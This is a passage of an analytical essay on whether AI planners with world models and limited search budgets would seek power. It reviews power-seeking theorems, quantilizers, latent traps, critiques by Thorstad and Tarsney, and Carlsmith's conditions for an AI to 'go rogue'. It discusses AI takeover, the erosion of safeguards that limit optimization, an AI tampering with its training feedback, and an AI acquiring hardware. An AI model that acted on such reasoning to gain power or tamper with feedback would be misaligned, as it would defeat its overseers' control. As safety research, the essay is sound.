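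If the bound holds on average over all targets, at least one target must be that hard to find. Gao and colleagues use this to show that for any search budget, there is a task with a small enough $\varepsilon$ on which the planner almost always fails. The planner's costs in this task are perfectly accurate, so a better world model wouldn't help. In their experiments, a planner with exact dynamics also failed on some tasks because it lacked good candidates.

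The bound depends heavily on how many numbers a plan contains. With 9,000 queries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 4.4 for a plan of four numbers, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For six numbers it is about 4.7%, and for ten numbers about 0.0002%. A plan of ten numbers covers only five steps for a ball that moves in two dimensions.

In the door example, scores don't guide the search either, so an adaptive planner's only advantage over random shooting is that it can avoid trying the same sequence twice. It would need about 4.9 million sequences for even odds, instead of 6.8 million.

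This bound describes a worst case, and most real tasks are much easier. Cai and colleagues' planner controlled a simulated dog using plans of 114 numbers and a few hundred samples per round. If only plans very close to a single target had earned any reward, the planner would almost certainly have failed. Presumably it succeeded in large part because nearly right plans scored nearly as well, so the search could improve its plans gradually. How well the bound applies to plans for gaining power therefore depends on whether a half-finished plan already improves the agent's score.

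The proof also assumes that the planner learns only each plan's cost, an assumption Gao and colleagues call essential. But a world model also predicts the states along the way. In the door example, a wrong action leads to an end state almost at once, so a search that discarded dead ends step by step would find the door in a few hundred model calls. The four standard procedures don't search this way, but a planner with a world model could.

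### Plans that look worse before they look better

Most scoring rules give different scores to different wrong plans, but those differences can lead a planner away from the right plan. In a non-greedy task, the first part of the right route makes the score worse, so a planner may prefer to stay where it is. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes greedy local minima as a common trap for planners that search by simulating action sequences.

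Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that such a task can stop a planner completely, even if its world model is exact and it always finds the best five-action plan. In their construction, an agent moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ toward a goal at $s = 2$, and each action increases $s$ by any amount from 0 to 1/8. The planner scores a plan by the squared straight-line distance between its end point and the goal,

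$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

where lower is better. At $s=-1$ the score is 18. Five full-sized actions bring the agent to $s=-0.375$, where the score is about 20.5, and every smaller movement also makes the score worse than 18. The best five-action plan is therefore to stay still. Nothing has changed at the next decision, so the agent stays still forever, although 24 full-sized actions would take it to the goal.

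Extending the horizon can solve this particular problem. From $s=-1$, the score first falls below 18 after eleven full-sized actions, so with a horizon of twelve the best plan is to move. Whether a planner finds that plan depends on where its search begins. A gradient planner that starts from the plan of staying still will stop there, because any small movement raises the score. If it starts with every action at half size, its first plan ends just beyond the worst point, and gradient descent then moves the endpoint toward the goal.

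Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a learned world model and a T-shaped block that the agent had to push into position. When the planner scored plans by their distance to the final goal, it failed in 125 of 128 cases, and in 100 of those failures the agent had nearly stopped moving by the end. When the researchers gave the same planner nearer targets, it succeeded in 89 cases, and in all of them the block's error grew at some point before it shrank. A planner that rejects any plan that temporarily increases the error would have missed these solutions.

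Zhao and colleagues call a region a latent trap if every short plan that leaves it looks worse than staying. They consider planners whose choice depends only on the current state and fresh random numbers, not on where the agent has been. Let $\bar q$ be the highest chance, over all states in the trap, that the agent's next step takes it out. Each further step keeps the agent inside with a probability of at least $1-\bar q$, so

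$$\Pr(\text{still trapped after } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\bar q)^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{steps trapped}] \ge \frac{1-\bar q}{\bar q}.$$

If $\bar q$ is 1%, the agent stays for at least 99 steps on average, and if $\bar q$ is zero, it never leaves. A larger search budget can change $\bar q$, but the chance of leaving doesn't rise above $\bar q$ however long the agent has been stuck.

The same calculation is less reassuring for an agent that runs for a long time. If the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the trap from every state in it, the chance that it is still there after 500 steps is under 1%. A trap with even a small exit probability therefore only delays the agent, though leaving the trap doesn't complete a long plan, since the agent may turn back at its next decision.

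Traps can also be easy to remove. Zhao and colleagues gave their planner a memory of the states it had visited in the current episode and added a penalty for plans that end near them. The change needed no training and added about 25 milliseconds to each planning step. On a long maze task with an existing world model, it raised the success rate from 44.7% to 100%. If traps keep an agent away from plans for gaining power, its developers could accidentally remove that protection while trying to improve its performance.

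### Limiting optimization on purpose

Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting how hard an agent optimizes. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$ over actions, which might describe how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, its estimate of how well they serve its goal, and picks at random, weighted by $P$, from the top fraction $q$. It imitates the base distribution when $q=1$ and acts almost like a maximizer when $q$ is very small.

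Picking from the top fraction $q$ makes an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. If $C(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's action distribution $Q$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[C].$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of its base distribution has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times, even if the designers don't know what the cost is. If people almost never try to seize control of resources, a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour will rarely try it either, even if its utility function favours doing so. *When to use quantilization* explains why a designer might trust such a distribution. People may forget some possible failures when they specify a reward, but they are less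 likely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

Random shooting satisfies the same bound with $q = 1/N$, because the cost of the best of $N$ samples can't exceed the total cost of all of them. But its base distribution is usually random noise, not human behaviour, so a plan that is very unlikely under it can be an obvious choice for a person, or the other way round. The cross-entropy method doesn't have this general guarantee, since each round moves the proposal distribution toward plans that scored well.

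MIRI reports that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The door example shows why repeated choices are a problem. Suppose a quantilizer with $q=0.2$ chooses a whole ten-action sequence, and all sequences are equally likely under its base distribution. It opens the door with a probability of at most 5 in 9.8 million. Now suppose it chooses one action at a time from five equally likely actions. The top fifth is always the single best action, so the quantilizer becomes a maximizer. It will open the door whenever its utility estimates cover enough future steps to favour doing so. Receding-horizon control also consists of many separate choices, and limiting each choice doesn't necessarily limit their combined effect.

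Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limiting how much optimization an agent does when it acts, based on the intuition that finding a way to cheat a reward takes more optimization than finding the behaviour designers want. According to the report, this probably wouldn't be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it would make the agent worse at planning and carrying out everything it does. A small search budget has the same drawback, because it hides distant plans for gaining power along with every other plan that is equally hard to find, including those the agent's users want. Developers therefore have a strong reason to improve the search.

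## The view that limited planners still tend to seek power

A better search would bring world-model planners closer to the optimal agents in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Two of those researchers, Turner and Tadepalli, later argued in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that agents don't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. They prove that agents which settle for "good enough", choose partly at random or even minimize their utility still favour the larger set of outcomes under most goals. The tendency depends on whether a change of goal can redirect the agent's choice. If so, the second half of the instrumental convergence thesis, as Thorstad splits it, might hold for a wide range of flawed agents, not only ideal ones.

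For a planner with a small search budget, though, the result holds only among the outcomes that its search has found.

### Three outcomes in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli start with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. A ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Surviving counts as a very mild form of seeking power because it keeps two endings available instead of one.

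The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. The table shows how often three kinds of agent survive under each assignment.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Boltzmann-rational agent | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
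| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The maximizer chooses the ending with the highest utility. When that ending is death, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping its utility with the apple's makes the apple best. Each utility function that makes death best therefore has two counterparts that make survival best. No two functions share a counterpart, which is why the maximizer survives in four of the six rows.

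A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each ending with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the ending's utility and the temperature $T$ (1 in the table) sets how random the choice is. The agent occasionally chooses a worse ending but follows the same pattern.

A satisficer picks at random among all endings whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. People sometimes hope that such an agent would be safer because it doesn't try to maximise utility. In this example it is indifferent between death and survival in four rows and favours survival in two. It obeys the rule that it must favour survival at least twice as often as death, but only because it never favours death.

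Averaged over the six rows, all three agents survive exactly two-thirds of the time. None of them treats an ending differently because of its name, so each agent chooses every ending equally often across all the possible orders of utilities. An agent that chose the ending with the lowest utility would also survive two-thirds of the time.

### Retargetability and the general proof

A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect its choice to other outcomes. To make this exact, let $\theta$ be the parameters and $f(X \mid \theta)$ the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set $X$. The orbit of $\theta$ is again the set of its permuted versions, such as the six rows of the table. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ that reverses the preference whenever the procedure favours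 $A$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

If $n$ permutations do this, and they never produce the same parameters twice, then in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}$$

where # means "the number of". The proof is the Pac-Man argument again, with $n$ counterparts instead of two. A procedure that always picks death, whatever its parameters, is not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

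Comparing sets of outcomes is easier in practice than checking a procedure's behaviour directly. $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ ways of swapping outcomes in pairs, each of which turns $A$ into a part of $B$ and leaves the other copies unchanged. For example, the set of cherry and apple contains two copies of the set containing only death, because death can be swapped with either cherry or apple.

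Suppose a procedure chooses from a fixed set of options, looks only at their expected utilities and ignores their labels. Relabelling the outcomes and their utilities together then changes nothing, so $f(A \mid u) = f(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot u)$. If $\phi$ turns $A$ into a part of $B$, and the procedure favours $A$ under the utility function $u$, then

$$f(A \mid \phi\cdot u) = f(\phi\cdot A \mid u) \le f(B \mid u) < f(A \mid u) = f(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot u) \le f(B \mid \phi\cdot u)$$

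The two ends of this chain show that the procedure favours $B$ after the relabelling. The argument holds even if the procedure chooses badly.

Counting copies also strengthens the earlier results. In the small environment with a left side, a right side and a shutdown state, Turner and Tadepalli show that at least three-quarters of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown, up from at least half, for agents that maximize average reward. In general, if one side contains 500 copies of the other side's final situations, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour the larger side.

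The theorem holds for quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, when that distribution is uniform over outcomes. For other base distributions the result is only conjectured, and the conjecture requires every outcome in $B$ to be at least as likely under the base distribution as every outcome in $A$. A quantilizer that imitates people who rarely seize resources wouldn't meet this condition, so its cost bound doesn't conflict with the theorem.

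But Turner has warned that people will resample a quantilizer until it does something interesting. Suppose a harmful plan has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% then has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of running it on each attempt. If only one attempt in 1,000 does anything its users find interesting, and they keep trying until one does, their chance of getting the harmful plan could be as high as 10%. Users of a planner with a small search budget could do much the same by rerunning it, or raising its budget, whenever its plans look dull.

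### Planners that know only some plans

The theorem also covers an agent that draws a few outcomes at random and keeps the best. Random shooting differs in that it draws action sequences. In the door example, an agent that drew a single end state at random, and could then go there, would go through the door 97% of the time, whereas a single random action sequence almost never does. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

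Turner has suggested a more realistic way to apply the result to planners with limited cognition. Such a planner chooses, perhaps imperfectly, among the outcomes it knows how to bring about. The result still holds if the power-seeking outcomes among these contain $n$ copies of the others.

To see what this condition requires in the door example, suppose the search has found all three near end states and $k$ of the 100 behind the door, and the planner picks the best of these. All $k+3$ are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the planner opens the door in a fraction $k/(k+3)$ of reward draws.

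| Far end states found ($k$) | Share of reward draws in which the planner opens the door |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

A planner has no tendency to open the door until its search reaches past it. If the search finds only one or two of the 100 end states on the far side, the near side still has more, so by the counting argument the planner will usually stay there. Once the search finds more than three, the far side has more, and the argument predicts that the planner is more likely to open the door than not. A planner that finds 27 opens it almost as often as an optimal planner does.

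Choosing badly among known plans does not change these averages. A Boltzmann-rational agent that knew the same $k+3$ end states would also open the door with an average probability of $k/(k+3)$, at any temperature. The protection comes entirely from the planner's failure to find the far end states, so a developer who made its final choice noisier without changing its search would not lower the average probability of opening the door.

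How fast $k$ grows depends on the search procedure. Random shooting with 9,000 samples opens the door in about 0.02% of reward draws, because it rarely finds even one far end state. The rate rises to about 21% with 10 million samples and about 75% with 100 million. But a planner that found the door once could keep the ten actions that open it and vary only the last choice. It would then need 99 more rollouts to cover all 100 end states behind the door, so $k$ could jump from 0 to 100 almost at once.

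The condition also relies on the table's assumption that the set of outcomes the planner finds doesn't depend on its goal. That is true of random shooting, which samples plans without using the scores, but the cross-entropy method, MPPI and gradient descent use the scores to direct their search. If a high reward moves from a near outcome to a distant one, these planners will choose the distant outcome only if the change also leads their search there, which it usually won't in the door example. Suppose a planner with a small budget goes to a near end state because that state has the highest reward. If we swap that reward with a far end state's, the planner will most likely go to a different near end state.

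Limited search weakens a planner's tendency to pursue distant plans for gaining power, but it can leave intact the tendency to seek power among the options the planner can find. Suppose one of the planner's first actions led to a shutdown state, with a reward drawn in the same way as the others. A planner that knew only this state and the three near end states would avoid shutdown in 75% of reward draws, without any long plan.

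### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects items in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room with a key and needs the key to leave.

They first consider redirecting an agent's first action rather than its final outcome. The player has five actions. Suppose it can survive only by climbing down. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four under most reward functions, and die. An agent that chooses by final outcome will climb down under most reward functions, because survival makes more outcomes possible. So the same counting argument can favour death or survival, depending on whether the goal concerns actions or outcomes.

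Trial and error is enough when the options are easy to try. In one of their examples, a learner has 100 trials to find which of five actions gives the highest reward. If it tries one of the four actions other than its current best in 20% of trials, its chance of never trying a given action is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. It therefore behaves much like a maximizer, and any four of the actions beat the fifth under at least four times as many reward functions. Random shooting in the door example is also trial and error, but each trial there has only a tiny chance of finding the option that matters.

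For longer-term behaviour, they look at the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room than for one who has stayed, since the points, items and surroundings can all differ. If there are $n$ times as many of these screens, an agent that picks the best reachable screen will leave the room under at least $n$ times as many reward functions as those under which it will stay.

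A reward function with a separate number for every screen would look like random noise to a person. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with only four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet at the end. A player who stays can finish with the key or with nothing. Leaving allows the player to finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, so a maximizer leaves under at least three times as many settings of the four numbers as it stays under.

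These results concern agents that find the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli then consider real training algorithms, starting with DQN (deep Q-network), from 2015. DQN scored zero on this game in published tests, so they infer that it never reached the first key. If so, and if rewards come only from items, DQN receives no reward in training, whatever the items are worth. Changing the four numbers can't change what it learns, so it stays in the first room under every goal. Its training process is not retargetable away from that room, for much the same reason that a planner with $k=0$ never opens the door.

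An algorithm that could explore three more rooms could finish with a sword, so if it stays in the first room to keep the key, the key must be worth more to it than the sword. Swapping the two values would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect even more retargetability from Go-Explore, an algorithm that records how to return to places it has already reached, and from planning algorithms that can reliably find high-scoring combinations of items.

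From this they speculate more broadly that progress in training and planning should make agents more retargetable, since more impressive algorithms are often more impressive because people can redirect them to more kinds of outcomes. In 2022 they thought reinforcement learning agents posed little danger of resisting shutdown because those agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions, not because their goals gave them no reason to resist. On this view, every improvement in search reduces the protection that came from the agents' limited abilities.

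There is little evidence for the claim. The paper's analysis of the game is theoretical, its only evidence about DQN is the published score, and leaving a room in a video game is very different from gaining power over people. The argument that search ability matters seems sound to me only in the sense the door example supports, which is that a goal can't lead an agent to pursue an outcome the agent never finds.

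Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure approaches a power-seeking one as it runs longer, the tendency will appear after some finite time. They don't estimate how long this takes, and it could be very long. In the door example, random shooting approaches optimal planning, but it needs about 35 million samples before it opens the door in half of reward draws.

Turner has described how the prediction might look in the video game Minecraft. Developers could reward agents for reaching different places within a million blocks of the start. Weak agents would wander near the start whatever their goal. Stronger ones would begin in similar ways under many goals, for example by taming a horse and travelling through the Nether, a region where moving one block is equivalent to moving eight in the ordinary world.

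### How better planning raises POWER

A planner that gets better at searching also gets more out of the state it is already in. Sub-optimal POWER, the version that Turner and colleagues suggest for agents that can't play optimally, captures this. If $\text{pol}(R,\gamma)$ is the best policy the agent knows for reward function $R$, the formula is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

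Here $s'$ is the state the agent reaches with its next action, $V$ is the return its own policy earns from $s'$, and the expectation averages over reward functions and over randomness in the agent's actions and the environment. The factor $1-\gamma^*$ turns the total into a reward per step, and the limit extends the definition to agents that don't discount.

Their example is the environment with two easy end states on one branch and three end states on the other, two of which are almost impossible to reach. Rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with no discounting. The environment stays the same, but the agent's sub-optimal POWER at the start rises as its planning improves. It is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random, 3/4 (the average of the best of three draws) for one that can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all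 five.

For the agent that knows only the easy end states, sub-optimal POWER is 2/3 on the branch with two easy end states and 1/2 on the other branch. The original definition gives 2/3 and 3/4, respectively. If this agent sought as much power as it could use, it would move away from the state that ranks higher under the theorems for optimal agents.

In the door example, a planner that knows $k$ far end states has a sub-optimal POWER of $(k+3)/(k+4)$ at the start. Its POWER rises from 0.75 when it knows none of them to 0.99 when it knows all 100. An agent can therefore gain power by improving its planning, without moving. If its world model included its own computing hardware, getting more hardware might be one of the more useful plans it could find, though neither the paper nor the planning experiments test this.

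### Which goals count

Like the theorems for optimal agents, these results give every permutation of a goal equal weight, although designers don't pick goals at random from those permutations. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The general theorem allows for a restricted set of goals, but that set must also include the permuted versions. If the designers in the door example only used reward functions that give the highest reward to a nearby end state, no permitted swap would send the planner through the door. The theorem would then give no reason to expect power-seeking, even with unlimited search.

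The sets of outcomes also have to match in the right way, and real environments are rarely regular enough for that. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply their main theorem to problems with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They add that their results are not concerning if the agent shares human interests, and seem less concerning if a change of goal can redirect the agent's actions but not its final outcomes. An agent whose final outcomes can't be redirected would also be less useful.

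Ranking three or more options by which is more likely under most versions of a goal can also give inconsistent results. Suppose an agent chooses among X, Y and Z with odds of 1:3:2 under one version of its goal, 2:1:3 under another and 3:2:1 under a third. X is then more likely than Y in two of the three versions, Y is more likely than Z in two, and Z is more likely than X in two.

Turner's later objection that reward functions are not goals has less force for world-model planners than for trained policies, because these planners do search for plans that score well under an explicit objective. The question is which objectives people will give them. Shuffling the *V-JEPA 2* robot's scores across all possible scenes would mostly produce objectives that no goal picture could express. People can redirect the robot by giving it a different picture, so a more relevant count would compare the pictures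 it would need power to achieve with those it wouldn't, weighting each picture by how often people would use it. Turner and Tadepalli don't attempt this count.

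## The view that power is not the default even for thorough planners

A planner could find a plan for gaining power, predict its results correctly and still choose something else. Several critics of the power-seeking theorems think most agents would do this. They doubt that counting shuffled versions of a goal reveals much about agents with the goals people would actually give them.

### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

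The fact that power would help with many goals is little evidence of what an agent will do. Thorstad is sure that more money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He still pursues money to some degree, since he wants his salary. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many kinds of agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorems establish it.

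The informal argument is that developers will probably give AI systems somewhat wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a somewhat wrong goal isn't enough to make a system dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but do no great harm. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed the harm. He doubts that advanced systems will go so badly wrong, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused. Its refusal is weak evidence about agents, since a model can give the right answer in a chat and still act differently when it carries out a plan.

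Thorstad also concedes that designers could get goals dramatically wrong if they had to write them as simple formulas. Many world-model planners have such goals. The *V-JEPA 2* robot's score measures only how far a predicted scene is from a goal picture, so it includes nothing like Thorstad's scruples about the bank unless the designers add it. But the robot also has little reason to seek power, because power wouldn't help it move a cup across a table. A planner with an equally simple score and a much more ambitious target would be a harder case for Thorstad.

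Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises what he calls the wise fool problem, in which theorists imagine an agent wise enough to overpower humanity, then model it as too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. But a world-model planner could be a wise fool, because its knowledge and its objective are separate. A better world model might predict people's objections more accurately, but those predictions would affect the planner's choice only if the score depended on them.

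In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, and so show at most that designers need to use some judgment when they choose a reward function. The theorems don't address whether good judgment will be enough.

### What the counting arguments count

Thorstad (2026) also criticises the counting of reward functions. In the small environment where an agent can go left, go right or enter a shutdown state, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each of these states, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or the right, so by the theorem of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

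Defenders could accept this result, but then designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second reply, but defenders who make it give up the idea that the number of states on each side predicts what an agent will do.

In the door example, the result depends heavily on how many of the 100 end states behind the door count as different. If each has its own independent reward, an optimal planner opens the door in 97% of reward draws. If they come in ten kinds with one reward each, the figure is 77%, and if they are so alike that they all share a single reward, it is 25%. Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which uses values for only four items, partly answers this objection, because a sword and a torch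 are different things. For a real agent, though, someone would have to decide which outcomes its objective treats as different.

Thorstad also objects that agents don't get their goals by shuffling values among options. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail and murder are also options, three-quarters of the possible shuffles rank a crime highest. He doesn't think this makes him lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing and moral learning made those other values unlikely. He argues that training on reasonably well-chosen data could do the same for an AI system. This objection depends on how well training works, which the theorems don't model.

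Even an agent that keeps its options open might have no reason to disempower people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Turner called his first result "practically irrelevant to alignment" for a different reason. Rewards determine which behaviour training strengthens, but the trained agent need not want reward or even represent it. In a post about Turner and Tadepalli's paper, he also called the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for alignment". Unlike the point about reward, this criticism applies fully to world-model planners, because a planner with a limited budget rarely has an optimal policy.

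### When more power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a core of the thesis against critics including Thorstad. He reads Thorstad's 2024 arguments as showing that the thesis lacks support. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards at every step. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, assign a utility to each final outcome, and maximize expected utility.

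At any point $t$ in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of probability distributions over outcomes, which Tarsney calls lotteries and writes $\mathcal L(t)$. The value of being at that point is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set:

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal L(t)} \mathbb{E}_l[u]$$

In the simplest sense, one point gives more power than another if its set contains all the other's lotteries and at least one more. Adding lotteries can't make the best available one worse, so no such agent loses by having more power. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and leaves every region of utility functions possible. He proves that the agent will then choose the more powerful point more than half the time. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction,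 the agent chooses the more powerful point with probability 1.

Survival fits this definition fairly well, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and so get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option keeps open everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two options, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. Under option A, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other nine become equally likely. Under option B, it raises one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

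| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which option most agents would take without knowing something about their goals.

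This gap matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of either to be tempted, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

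Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and everyone would go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects more conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves a formal treatment to later work.

His results also assume that the agent finds the best lottery in each set. A planner that samples plans can do worse when it has more options. Suppose 1 in 100 of its possible plans is good, and a more powerful position adds so many useless plans that only 1 in 10,000 is good. With 100 random draws, its chance of finding a good plan falls from 63% to 1%.

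### Long plans in an unpredictable world

A long plan for gaining power is also less attractive if nobody can predict where it will lead. In November 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns over long horizons. They compared strategy to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods but lose their advantage over longer ones. An AI engineer would therefore have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

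Extra accuracy might help little because prediction errors can compound. If the error doubles at every step, cutting the initial error to a thousandth lets a planner predict only about ten steps further ahead. More search on the same world model doesn't reduce the error.

Barak and Edelman also point to cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 on average, while doctors scored 7.4. They argue that if long-range strategy depended mainly on fast information processing, companies would choose leaders with higher scores. This evidence covers a narrow range of human ability and partly reflects how companies pick executives, so we can infer little from it about machines that process far more information than any person.

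One reader objects in a comment under the essay that an AI needs only one long strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every long strategy fails. Another points out that scientists, whom the essay treats as having short-term goals, also pursue long programmes.

Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a successful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that such an AI would beat people who have powerful short-term AI tools, and suggest that developers might extract such tools from long-term systems. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Edelman, posting as benedelman, conceded that this extraction would probably be extremely hard.

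A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* describes how short-term training could lead to long-term training. Suppose a business trains an AI to write code and rewards it based on quick feedback. If the AI learns to tamper with that feedback, the business has a reason to judge it by results over a longer period instead. Developers could therefore train for longer horizons even if nobody set out to build a long-term strategist.

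Unpredictability can also make power more useful. Suppose the agent in the door example learns the rewards only just before its last choice. It can then expect a reward of 0.75 from the best of three draws on the near side and 0.99 from the best of 100 on the far side. Without discounting, it should always open the door, whereas if it knew the rewards in advance, it should open the door 97% of the time.

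Uncertainty along the route has the opposite effect. If each of the ten actions has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure leaves the agent in a random near end state, trying to open the door is worth only 0.67 and the agent should stay on the near side. With a 5% chance of failure, the attempt is worth 0.79 and the agent should make it. If the agent could notice a failed step and plan again, the attempt would be worthwhile at higher failure rates. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest against elaborate plans that one surprise would ruin, and weaker against collecting resources that would be useful in many possible futures.

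### When trying to take power is rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report in 2021 on the risk from power-seeking AI. In an essay of February 2025, he says that his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and sets out the conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally "go rogue", or seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. Four of them concern planning:

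- The AI can search over plans, choose between them and carry one out.
- Planning actually drives its behaviour.
- It follows a plan consistently enough to complete it.
- Its search includes a plan for going rogue, which requires a world model good enough to recognize routes to power and what power would be useful for.

World-model planners meet the first two conditions by design, at least for simple tasks. The third can be harder to meet for a planner that starts each search from scratch and may lose a good plan halfway through. A small search budget mostly affects the fourth.

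Two more conditions concern motivation. The AI has to care about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith thinks developers are likely to build AI agents that meet the planning and motivation conditions, or come close, because useful agents need most of the same abilities. He is less sure about incentives, since going rogue also has to beat the AI's best alternative. He doesn't assume that AIs strictly maximize expected value, but a simple version of the comparison is

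$$p\,(V - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the value of the power gained, $I$ is how much the AI dislikes what it must do to get it, $F$ is how bad failure would be, and $S$ is the value of the best alternative.

His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that $V$ is 10, $I$ is 2, $F$ is 6 and $S$ is 2. The left side comes to 1, so she keeps her job. With the same values, she would steal the money if her chance of success rose above about 57%.

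A larger search budget could have the same effect on a planner, by letting it find a plan that is more likely to succeed or that avoids actions the AI dislikes. In the extreme case, an AI could take over the world easily and by many routes. Its fear of failure and its dislike of particular methods would hardly matter, and even a slight preference for having power could be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on this extreme case, which is also where Tarsney finds the thesis most predictive.

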